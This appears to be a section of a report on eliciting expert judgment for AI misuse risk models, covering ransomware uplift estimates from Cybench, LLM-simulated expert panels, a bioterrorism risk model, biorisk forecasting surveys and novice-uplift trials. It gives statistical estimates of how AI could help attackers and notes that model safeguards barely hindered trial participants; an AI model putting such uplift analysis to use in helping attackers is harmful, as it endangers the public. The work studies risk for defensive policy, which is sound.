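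Murray and colleagues described the AI's capability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles for testing hacking skill. Cybench lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The experts saw five puzzles in order of difficulty. For each, they estimated the criminals' chance of success if this were the hardest puzzle the AI could solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to read the description, make a private estimate, discuss it within one of two groups and revise it. These steps came from the IDEA protocol, a standard procedure for collecting expert estimates.

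The two groups' final estimates were far apart. The table averages the final answers that Murray and colleagues published for each person, and labels each group by how high its estimates were.

| Hardest puzzle the AI can solve (fastest human time) | High group | Low group |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (figure supplied) | 25% | 25% |
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
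| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For an AI model that could solve the hardest of the five puzzles, the high group's average implies an uplift ratio of 2.9 and the low group's implies 1.5. The high group reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves difficult technical problems would help them a lot. They also thought the hardest puzzles were close to real malware work. The low group pointed out that a puzzle is one isolated problem, while real malware development involves many problems that affect one another. They added that few people know how to get good work out of an AI model.

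The groups disagreed about how well success on a benchmark predicts success at a crime. Someone could accept everything the other group knew about hacking and still hold either view. One participant in the low group admitted that they couldn't have solved the four-hour puzzle in four hours, yet thought an AI model that could solve it would raise the criminals' chances by only eight percentage points. Years of breaking into networks help a person judge how hard a puzzle is, but a model's usefulness to a mediocre gang also depends on how well it handles long, messy tasks and how well the gang uses it.

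Hacking knowledge clearly affected the estimates only for the two-hour puzzle. That puzzle took the fastest human team almost three times as long as the 42-minute puzzle, but the high group's average estimate went down slightly. One member of the group explained that the puzzle was more tedious than difficult and that a model able to solve it might not be much use for anything else.

Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag tasks won't help settle the dispute. They prefer uplift studies that measure the step in question directly, as the Active Site trial did for some laboratory skills.

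### How much weight the workshop can bear

The sample was very small. Of the twenty people invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues then excluded responses from two people after learning that they had misread the question. For the three hardest puzzles, the published table has answers from only five people, three in the high group and two in the low group.

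Those five answers may not be five independent opinions. The two remaining members of the low group gave identical final estimates for each of the last three puzzles. Before the final round, one of them wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about how well a puzzle represents a real network and less about how hard it is. On the four-hour puzzle, discussion raised the high group's average from 52% to 58% and left the low group's at about 33%. The gap between the groups had been narrow on the first puzzle, before people had heard much from one another. The group someone was in may therefore have influenced their estimates as much as what they knew, and Goldman's warning about counting people who follow each other as separate opinions applies to both groups.

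Several participants also had different situations in mind. They asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, how good they were at using AI, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. One person lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after talking to the others. Some said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty tempted them to raise their estimate each time, which would exaggerate the effect of more capable models.

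In their summary, Murray and colleagues say that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. For the hardest puzzle they showed, all five final answers were outside that second range, with three people saying 70% or more and two saying 38%. A minister who read only the summary would think the experts were unsure, but most of them were fairly sure of one of two incompatible views.

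The organisers chose participants who knew both security and AI, drawing them from think tanks, universities, companies and government agencies, so they weren't a cross-section of working hackers. One was a co-author of the paper. Three of those who agreed to be named later became co-authors of SaferAI's second study, so the two studies are less independent than unrelated studies would be.

### The December 2025 study

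The second study is the source of the nine cybersecurity models described earlier. For one of those models, Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts to estimate the effect of AI on a ransomware attack by a gang of about ten people against a company with between 75 and 250 employees. Nine experts took part. Each made about fifty estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The work took weeks or months, so the people who agreed to it may well differ from the 34 who didn't.

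This time the figures for attacks without AI came from threat reports, past cases and official statistics, and one outside expert checked the figures. Murray and colleagues usually accepted the expert's corrections, but they worry that someone who sees a finished model will tend to stay close to its numbers.

The experts disagreed more about quantities (attackers, attempts and damage) than about probabilities of success. As the imagined AI became more capable, their disagreement about quantities grew, while the spread in their probabilities, which cannot go above 100%, stayed about the same.

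The experts' reasons suggest that this ceiling isn't the whole explanation. On the number of attackers, some argued that the hardest part of becoming a ransomware criminal isn't technical. The LockBit gang, for instance, asked would-be partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and AI doesn't help with that. Others expected newcomers to manage without an established gang, which prompted the objection that victims are more likely to pay criminals with a known name. On the number of attempts, the experts mostly agreed that AI could save a gang a lot of time. They were less sure that the gang would want to use that time for more attacks, since more attacks attract more police attention.

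People who break into networks for a living get little practice at answering these questions about how criminals recruit, earn and stay out of prison, so this looks like a case of Kahneman and Klein's fractionated expertise. Probability estimates also varied widely for the stage at which intruders move from one part of a network to another. Intruders can do this by tricking people or by exploiting security flaws, and the discussion suggested that only a very capable AI would help with exploiting flaws. Some argued that even a capable model wouldn't do better than skilled people already do, while others expected a large gain if AI could automate hours of their work.

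### Whether outliers knew they were outliers

Murray and colleagues also looked at whether experts who disagreed with the group were less certain. For every estimate, they measured the distance between an expert's best guess and the group's average, and the width of the expert's plausible range, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. The correlation is 1 if the expert's ranges always widen as their answers get further from the average, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

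The nine experts' scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. An expert near 0.8 gave wide ranges when their estimates were far from everyone else's, while an expert near 0.08 was about as confident when disagreeing with the group as when agreeing.

The score is a better reason to ask the second kind of expert what they know than to give them less weight. It doesn't measure calibration, because nobody knows the true answers, and Murray and colleagues note that all the experts might be far from the truth. A person who knows something the others don't should be confident while disagreeing with them.

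Two other odd answers are hard to interpret for the same reason. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, and seems not to have noticed the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. That may have been careless, but it's also roughly how someone should answer if they share the low group's view from March and think puzzle results are almost no evidence about crime.

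### Simulated experts

Nine people working for weeks could cover only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues simulated experts by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the same questions in the roles of five different security specialists. One human expert looked over the results for implausible numbers.

On the ransomware scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies its factors together, the differences compound, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Sometimes they expected less uplift from a more capable AI than from a less capable one,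 which makes no sense when the more capable one can do everything the other can.

This matters for the finding that seven of the nine models showed more risk with current AI than without it. The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. Murray and colleagues trace these falls partly to the simulated experts' view that current AI tools would get in the way of such attackers, and partly to the ranges they gave. The second cause is easiest to see with invented numbers. For quantities, the model calculates an average as

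average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose that without AI the best guess is 20 attacks a year, with a range from 10 to 200. The average is about 48, because a small chance of a very high number pulls it up. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the best guess to 25 but narrows the range to between 15 and 40, which lowers the average to about 26. The model's average therefore falls by nearly half, even though the expert predicted that AI would increase attacks.

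Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated both SaferAI studies with panels of five simulated specialists, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz co-authored the December study, so the check isn't fully independent. Like Murray and colleagues, they found that the simulated panels' estimates were close to the humans' for probabilities but diverged for the numbers of attackers and attempts. When the AI was very capable, Opus 4.1's estimates of uplift in those numbers were higher than the humans', whereas Sonnet 4.5's had been lower, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the model.

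On the March puzzles, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from the high group by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. An organisation that used the simulated panel would have adopted the high group's reading of the benchmark, perhaps without knowing that another existed. Both simulated panels put the chance of success with the two-hour puzzle at between 51% and 61%, compared with 39% for the high group. They seem to have treated the long solving time as a sign of difficulty, whereas at least one human had noticed that the puzzle was merely tedious.

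Giving the models different roles made little difference. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialist roles with five identical superforecaster roles, the March estimates moved by 2 to 3 points on average. In their repeat of the December study, two roles played by one model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by 0.5 after they had seen a summary of the panel's answers. The same role played by two different models still differed by 4.4 points after that summary. A panel of five roles is therefore closer to one adviser consulted five times than to five advisers, so agreement within the panel is weak evidence that its estimates are right.

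The best evidence for simulated experts comes from questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz asked their panels to predict how well particular AI systems had scored on three security benchmarks, given the other systems' results. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were usually within about 6 percentage points of the true score, and their errors grew when the researchers hid the systems' names. However, the plausible ranges they gave contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. These tests show that a model can estimate a missing benchmark score, but not that it can estimate crime from benchmark results, which is the step the humans disagreed about.

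Simulated panels are more useful for finding faults in the questions. In the December study, one question asked about the ransom a victim pays. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the payment alone. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the models' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. The organisers of the March workshop could confirm misreadings only by talking to people afterwards, when it was too late to ask again.

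### What could check the estimates

Scores on the benchmarks have risen a lot since the first workshop. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in 2024, and by the autumn of 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 55% of the tasks its developer, Anthropic, had tried. BountyBench, the other benchmark in the December study, uses real security flaws that companies paid people to find. The best published score for finding them was 12.5% in October 2025, but Murray and colleagues warned that the public ranking did not yet include newer models. Both 2025 scores are now a year old, and current models have almost certainly passed them.

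Neither SaferAI study produced a checkable, dated forecast, because the experts estimated what would happen if AI reached a certain level without saying when it would. But such estimates become predictions about the present once a model reaches that level. Murray and colleagues judged from Sonnet 4.5's overall score that it could handle Cybench tasks of up to about 43 minutes, although it reliably solved only those under 21 minutes on the first attempt. The 43-minute figure is close to the 42-minute puzzle from the March workshop. If that figure is right, criminals with an unrestricted model of that kind should already be succeeding about 42% of the time by the high group's estimate, or about 28% by the low group's.

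About 85 attempts by comparable gangs would be enough to tell those two figures apart, with an 80% chance of a statistically clear answer. But the count would have to include failed attempts, which criminals don't publish and victims often don't notice. An experiment could record the failures if teams with and without AI tried the same step against a test network. Murray and colleagues doubt that anyone could run a realistic version for the most capable state attackers, and an experiment can only test the AI systems available at the time.

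Total damage is easier to observe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses don't visibly change, its makers should review it. That check would catch a gross overestimate, but it could miss a smaller error because ransom payments ordinarily vary. The SaferAI models also leave out defenders' responses to AI. If losses stayed flat, the experts might have overestimated how much AI helps criminals, or defenders might have used AI just as well.

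## Policy and threat-analysis expertise

Intelligence analysts, terrorism researchers and arms-control specialists study how many people want to carry out an attack, which virologists and penetration testers get little practice judging. Most of these threat specialists' work has nothing to do with AI, but a decision-maker needs their estimates because the effect of a given uplift ratio depends on how many attacks people attempt.

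### Who tries and what stops them

Threat specialists know how earlier attackers chose their weapons. A contagious disease could kill an attacker's own supporters, and Righetti cites evidence that al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. Most terrorists also want attention for a cause, and a bomb is an easier way to get it.

Specialists also have data on how attackers get caught, but the findings are mixed. In one study that Righetti cites, 26% of lone attackers told somebody their specific intentions, and in another, 76% of them leaked something. A third study found that an average of about 1,900 days passed between lone attackers' first preparations and their arrest. Governments can also be slow to notice. US authorities found an illegal biology laboratory in Reedley, California, because of a building violation. According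 to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the US BioWatch programme, which is meant to detect germs released in cities, has often raised false alarms over naturally occurring microbes.

The effect of AI uplift also depends on how long would-be attackers persist. Righetti estimates that of those who put in one month of work, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. An AI system that shortened a year of learning to nine months would therefore help very few of them. To raise the overall success rate much, it would have to help people who would otherwise give up within three to six months. The evidence for these figures is thin. They are based mainly on a colleague's reading of how long past plots took and a survey, and Righetti checked them against how quickly people abandon diets and gym memberships.

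Attempt rates also change. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, so even an accurate count of past attempts may not predict next year's number well.

### What they have to take from others

The invented threat analyst in the example panel gives three numbers, but only the number of attempts per year draws on the analyst's training. The chance of success without AI and the uplift ratio depend on how hard the laboratory work is and what AI models can do, which threat specialists have to learn from others.

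Threat analysts don't always have technical experts to learn from. *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that the intelligence analysts responsible for biological threats have only limited, ad hoc links with science advisers. Expert panels can have the same gap. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* surveyed German, Austrian and Swiss biosecurity specialists about several converging technologies, but left out specialists in those technologies because its focus was biosecurity. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours, who had heard warnings about easy bioterrorism for twenty years, wanted people who understand AI, biosecurity and security to work out a better baseline together.

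The Belfer Center brief also criticizes many assessments for dwelling on narrow technical details and neglecting the social factors that affect whether terrorists succeed. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, says that policy circles have portrayed bioterrorism as imminent despite little analysis of who the attackers might be. If both are right, some official warnings are weakest on the attackers and their social circumstances, which threat specialists should know best.

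### Evidence that outsiders cannot inspect

A threat specialist can always answer a sceptic by saying that the real evidence is secret. This may be true, since police don't publicise every plot they stop, and American local forces have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes to the federal government. Public records list about eight incidents in the United States this century involving ricin, a poison made from castor beans, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists whom Righetti consulted felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is over thirty times the rate of recorded incidents.

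A gap that large would matter a great deal to his estimate of the risk of a lone-actor epidemic. He already assumes an attempt rate for science and engineering graduates that is three times what the known cases suggest, so a thirtyfold undercount would raise it another tenfold. If the same were true of everyone else in his model, his estimate for today would rise from 0.15% a year to about 1.5%, slightly above the top of his range. But readers have to take the specialists' belief about ricin on trust, and ricin is much easier to make than a virus.

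In Goldman's account, a novice who can't follow an expert's evidence can at least hope that other experts will check it. Secrecy excludes most of those experts and can hide that the remaining ones rely on the same source, as happened with prewar intelligence on Iraq's weapons.

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons and that most parts of its programme were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of about a thousand people led by a CIA appointee, searched the country and questioned its scientists. It found no stockpiles and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological weapons in the early 1990s. It also found no direct evidence of military work on new ones after 1996.

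A presidential commission then investigated the mistake. Nearly all the intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories, a central part of the 2002 assessment, came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence handled him, and American analysts worked from its reports. Several agencies agreed about the laboratories, but their agreement was no more reliable than his word, and outsiders could not have known that.

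The analysts were partly right. Iraq had hidden a real programme until 1995, and the Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to revive his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Knowing Iraq's history and Saddam's wishes helped the analysts judge intentions, but it also led them to treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Western governments had made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, and learned how large its secret biological programme was only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989.

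The experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting suggested publishing the general findings of uplift studies and sharing sensitive details through protected channels. A similar approach could work for threat intelligence if some of the people with access had no part in the original assessment. A minister with clearance could ask those people how many separate sources support a claim and which component the secret evidence is about. A file on foiled plots, for example, may be excellent evidence about attempts but no evidence about whether a chatbot can teach cell culture.

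### How far the specialists agree

Crystal Boddie and colleagues tried to measure expert agreement in *Assessing the bioweapons threat* (Science, 2015). *Risk* (2015), a blog post that reproduces part of an Ars Technica article on the study, describes a panel of 59 people, including current and former US officials, academics and people from industry. Like many panels of "biosecurity experts", it mixed backgrounds in biology, medicine, public health, national security and international affairs. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, review one another's answers and can then change their own.

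Participants estimated the chance that a large-scale biological attack would affect at least 100 people within ten years. Their estimates ranged from 1% to 100%, with an average of 57.5%. If the risk is the same every year, a 1% chance over ten years is about 0.1% a year, and a 57.5% chance is about 8% a year. People with a background in biology gave lower estimates, and baby boomers gave higher ones than younger participants.

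Some of this spread may come from participants interpreting the question differently. In 1984 the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, making about 750 people ill and killing nobody. One participant may have counted an attack like that, while another may have been thinking of plague released in a subway.

More than ten years have passed, and no attack of that size appears to have happened. That refutes the 100% estimate but is only weak evidence for choosing among the others. The lowest estimate implied a 99% chance of no such attack in ten years and the average implied 42.5%, so the outcome favours the lowest estimate over the average by a factor of only 2.3.

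Earlier warnings have fared no better. Experts surveyed by Senator Richard Lugar in 2005 put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at about 50%. Whether they were right depends partly on whether the chlorine bombs that insurgents used in Iraq in 2006 and 2007 count. In 2008 a commission set up by Congress called a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction "more likely than not" by the end of 2013. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* says the commission's report arguably didn't substantiate this prediction. In 2010 specialists at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the commission exaggerated the bioterrorist threat, and that the scenarios behind such fears often used unrealistic figures for diseases and ignored how hard it would be for terrorists to organise an attack. *A review of the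 question of WMD terrorism* (2019) noted that about 25 years had passed since the attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo set off predictions of mass casualties within five or ten years.

The sceptics have the better record so far, though a few quiet decades can't rule out a risk of 1% a year. The people who issue warnings can also reply that the warnings led governments to take precautions, though nobody can test this.

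Specialists seem to agree more about what governments should do than about how great the danger is. In *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government*, Watson, Watson and colleagues (2017) asked American biosecurity specialists about laboratory research into possible biological weapons. The results supported federal research of this kind with continued oversight, although the group needed further discussion to settle which experiments should be off limits. People can agree that a precaution is worthwhile even when their estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold, so a joint letter from threat specialists is weak evidence that they share an estimate.

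### An estimate with the working shown

In *Danger Zone Terrorism Risk Theory Practice and Evolution*, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point calls existing approaches to terrorism risk fragmented in theory and practice. Righetti's report sets out a threat specialist's reasoning step by step. He divides potential attackers into three groups and estimates how many could make a virus as complex as influenza, how many of those would get past practical obstacles such as the police, and how many would try. The last row of the table below gives the product of his central figures.

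| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (today → with AI) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million able to | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
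| Attacks per thousand years | 6.0 → 12.1 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.5 → 10.4 |

That makes about 8 attacks per thousand years today and 57 with AI. Righetti assumes that one in five would cause an epidemic, meaning at least 10,000 deaths, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. His simulations, which draw each input from a range, give 0.15% and 1.05%. Biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk today and a fifth with AI.

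Changing only the graduates' laboratory success rate raises the yearly chance to about 0.5%. Righetti also assumes that AI would help the other two groups, which raises it to 0.7%. The rest of the rise to 1.1% comes from assuming that twice as many capable graduates and other people would try. Nearly half of the increase therefore depends on a judgment about motives, which laboratory trials can't check.

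He grades the evidence for each input. It is strongest for the number of people, which he estimates by scaling American statistics on degrees and wealth up to the world, and for deaths, where he can use records of natural pandemics. For practical obstacles he uses comparisons, such as a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It contains 48 cases of individuals seeking biological agents, of whom 10 succeeded. He adjusts this success rate upwards because anyone able to make a virus is probably better than average at other things too.

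The evidence is weakest for laboratory success, willingness to try and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. About two roughly comparable cases in thirty years suggest that 0.01 attempts are made per million graduates each year, while the rate of plots against American presidents suggests 0.1. He settles on 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. His one-in-five chance of an epidemic draws heavily on private conversations with experts, and he offers further details only to some decision-makers because they are sensitive. Most readers therefore can't inspect this evidence, but they can see which number it affects.

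Publishing the working also lets people outside government find errors, which they couldn't do with a classified assessment. Righetti puts the share of graduates who would get past the practical obstacles at 26% in his detailed tables, 33% in his summary table and 50% in his text. Using 50% for both graduates and other people would raise the estimate for the AI scenario from 1.1% to about 2%.

### What the reviewers' agreement is worth

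The six subject specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians than Righetti, and their ranges overlapped heavily with his. The review probably improved the model. Several readers of an earlier draft pointed out that people who succeed in the laboratory are more likely to succeed at the remaining steps, which is why he made the upward adjustment.

The reviewers' agreement shows that people with different training could go through the steps without finding the result absurd. It can't show that the steps are right, because the reviewers worked within a structure he had designed. It also adds little evidence about the weakest inputs, since most of the reviewers had probably never seen better data on them than he had.

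Close medians can also hide wide disagreement. Righetti drew on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for his inputs. Its respondents' answers about novices' chances in the laboratory spanned several orders of magnitude. Their answers on whether a known virus design could start an epidemic fell into a high cluster and a low one, so the median may be a number that few of them believe.

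The remaining difference could still change a decision. Righetti's figures imply that AI would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. He values these at about $100 billion, which he treats as the threshold for "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. The reviewers' medians rise from 2,000 to 8,000 expected deaths, and the increase of 6,000 comes to about $53 billion at the same value per life. Righetti describes the two sets of estimates as mostly matching, but only his puts the harm above the threshold, while the reviewers' puts it at about half that level.

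## Familiarity with AI systems

Righetti's higher estimates apply only once an AI system crosses certain thresholds, and a threat analyst usually can't tell whether a system has done so. A system would cross his "AI Lab Coach" threshold, for example, if a randomised trial showed the gain among science and engineering graduates that his model assumes. Crossing another threshold, for helping to identify viruses that could cause an epidemic, could raise his estimate from 14,000 expected deaths a year to 50,000. Judging how close today's models are to these thresholds takes some knowledge of AI.

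"Knowing AI" can mean any of three abilities. Someone skilled at getting useful work out of current models can better judge how much a determined user could gain. Someone who understands how researchers test models can better judge what a high score implies for a person at a lab bench. The third ability is predicting progress, which matters because an uplift ratio measured on last year's models may be wrong for this year's. These abilities don't always go together. A programmer who uses AI all day may not know how benchmarks work, and someone who writes a benchmark may be unable to predict when a model will pass it.

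Few people know both AI systems and weapons or computer intrusion. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists the lack of expertise in both AI development and the fields at risk as one limit of relying on human experts. The workshop's participants considered specialists in the risk itself the most valid source of estimates, but also a scarce one.

### What a test score means

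Virologists averaged about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of troubleshooting questions. Someone who knows how evaluations work would ask why they scored so low in their own subject. The test's format may explain much of it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that each question offers four to ten statements, and the answerer must select every true one and no others.

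Suppose a question has five statements and a virologist judges each correctly 74% of the time, independently of the rest. The virologist would then get the whole question right 0.74⁵, or about 22%, of the time. A model that judges 90% of statements correctly would score 0.9⁵, or 59%, which is roughly what the leading models had reached. So the gap between 22% and 59% could reflect a gap between 74% and 90% on single judgments. That's still a clear lead, but a score of 22% doesn't mean that a virologist's advice is wrong four times out of five. The virologists also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask colleagues, as they would at work.

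Despite its quirks, a test measures a model more reliably than trying it out does. If a model can answer 59% of such questions, a virologist who asks it ten will typically get a score about 16 percentage points too high or too low by chance. Over the test's 322 questions, the typical error is less than 3 points.

Judging from the score how a model would do on a real task is harder. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* asks security experts to infer what broader abilities a model would have if it could solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty. This question is more about AI than about hacking, and much the same question split the experts at SaferAI's March 2025 workshop into two camps. The method gives its experts forecasting advice and short calibration exercises, which should help them put numbers on their beliefs but probably don't teach them much about AI.

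### The 2025 biorisk survey

Biology experts made a similar inference for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Both groups then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a given level of ability by early 2026, and for scenarios with some safeguards in place. The table gives four of the experts' median estimates.

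| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent users from getting round safeguards and DNA suppliers must screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, 11 in biosecurity only and eight in wet-lab biology only. More than three-quarters had doctorates. The institute recruited the experts from leading molecular biology labs, an engineering-biology consortium, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. The superforecasters, chosen for their results in geopolitical tournaments, gave answers similar to the experts'. The institute's summary doesn't break down the answers by familiarity with AI. Some of the workshop attendees probably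 knew a good deal about it, but the published medians don't show whether they answered differently.

Together, the answers imply that a high score on a written test is at least as worrying as an AI system that actually enables half of non-experts to make influenza, which is hard to defend. The difference between 1.5% for the test and 1.25% for the practical ability is small, and the experts may have assumed that a model so good at the test would have other abilities too. But a later panel's answers suggest that the test figure is too high. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters for the Active Site trial what the risk would be if half the participants in such a trial succeeded, and the median answer was 1.3%, close to the first panel's 1.25% for practical ability.

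The median respondent expected a model to match the top team only after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio compared OpenAI's o3 with five teams of virologists, they found that it already matched the best team by April 2025. The institute thinks models had probably also passed its threshold for answering long questions about biological threats.

This affects the 0.3% figure, because a person's overall estimate has to average over the cases they think possible:

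overall risk = p × (risk if a model matches the team) + (1 − p) × (risk if none does)

Here p is the chance of a match by early 2026. An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% given a match can't consistently put p above 20%, even if they see no risk without a match. If they put p at 5%, their estimate without a match is about 0.24%. Once the match has happened, p is 1 and the expert's figures give a risk of 1.5%. The medians may come from different people, so this calculation is exact only for someone who gave both answers. Still, a minister who quotes this survey's 0.3% as the experts' view of today's risk is relying on an AI forecast that proved wrong within months.

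Switching to 1.5% isn't clearly right either. The institute surveyed the forecasters for the Active Site trial after o3 had matched the virologists, and their median was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of a disaster. They were a different panel, and some may not have heard about o3's result, or may have thought it mattered less than the earlier panel had expected.

Virologists and superforecasters both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI benchmark scores. People who follow AI closely might have done better, but the survey's summary doesn't show whether they did.

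Much of the evidence about AI and biology also comes from an overlapping group of people. Righetti, whose model draws on the survey, co-authored it. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio co-authored both the survey and the study of novices by Zhang and colleagues, so the results aren't fully independent.

### Novices with AI and models alone

Zhang and colleagues measured how much AI helps beginners with written and computational biology problems. Ten people from non-science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer computing tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without it. People with AI could use several models together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Claude models, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those without AI had only the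 ordinary internet.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), so 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio too. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an uplift ratio of about 3.5.

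The ratio also varied a lot between tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, a ratio of 5.4, while virologists scored 22.2%. But on a long virology design task, people with AI scored 53% and people without it 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the key published paper, and suspect that this removed AI's advantage in finding it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, so the result is shaky. A good evaluator would want to know details like these before quoting a single ratio.

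The hypothetical AI evaluator's uplift ratio of 5 is about the same as the virology test result. The Active Site trial used models from the same year, but its estimate for the core laboratory tasks was only 1.32. An evaluator who assumed the written test result would hold in the laboratory would have expected AI to help beginners far more than it did.

The novices often did worse with the models than the models did alone.

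| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions | 27.8% | 10.7% (average model), 21.1% (best model) |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam. A simpler explanation may be that a few participants found questions from that test posted online in full. The researchers stopped using the test early.

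On the molecular biology test, novices with hours to spend and access to several leading models scored about half as high as a model did alone, though some of them had tested language models before. Most tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to believe when comparing answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so novices seem to have lost points partly by overruling or weakening good answers.

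A virologist who tries a chatbot for an afternoon and comes away unimpressed has learned what they can get out of it, which may be much less than it can do. Users' impressions of how much AI helped them aren't reliable either. Novices using AI were right about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. When asked which kind of help was most useful, 35% chose explanations of concepts and 12% chose error detection. But an automated analysis of their answers found that AI made major error correction much more common and didn't significantly change how often people explained things for themselves.

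The same results should make AI specialists careful. Many attackers may use a model as clumsily as these novices did, so the model's own score is closer to an upper limit on the help it can give than to an estimate of that help. An attacker could reach that limit on a written test by copying out the model's answer, but would still have to do the work in a laboratory.

Specialists can also say whether a model's safeguards would stop a novice from getting that far. The safeguards seem to have done little in this study, since about 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with them.

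### When AI experts expected too much

People who know AI well can also overestimate it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a METR trial of 16 software developers working on projects they had an average of five years' experience with. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models.

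Before the results were known, several groups had forecast how AI would change the time a task took.

| | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers beforehand | 24% less |
| Estimate by the developers afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

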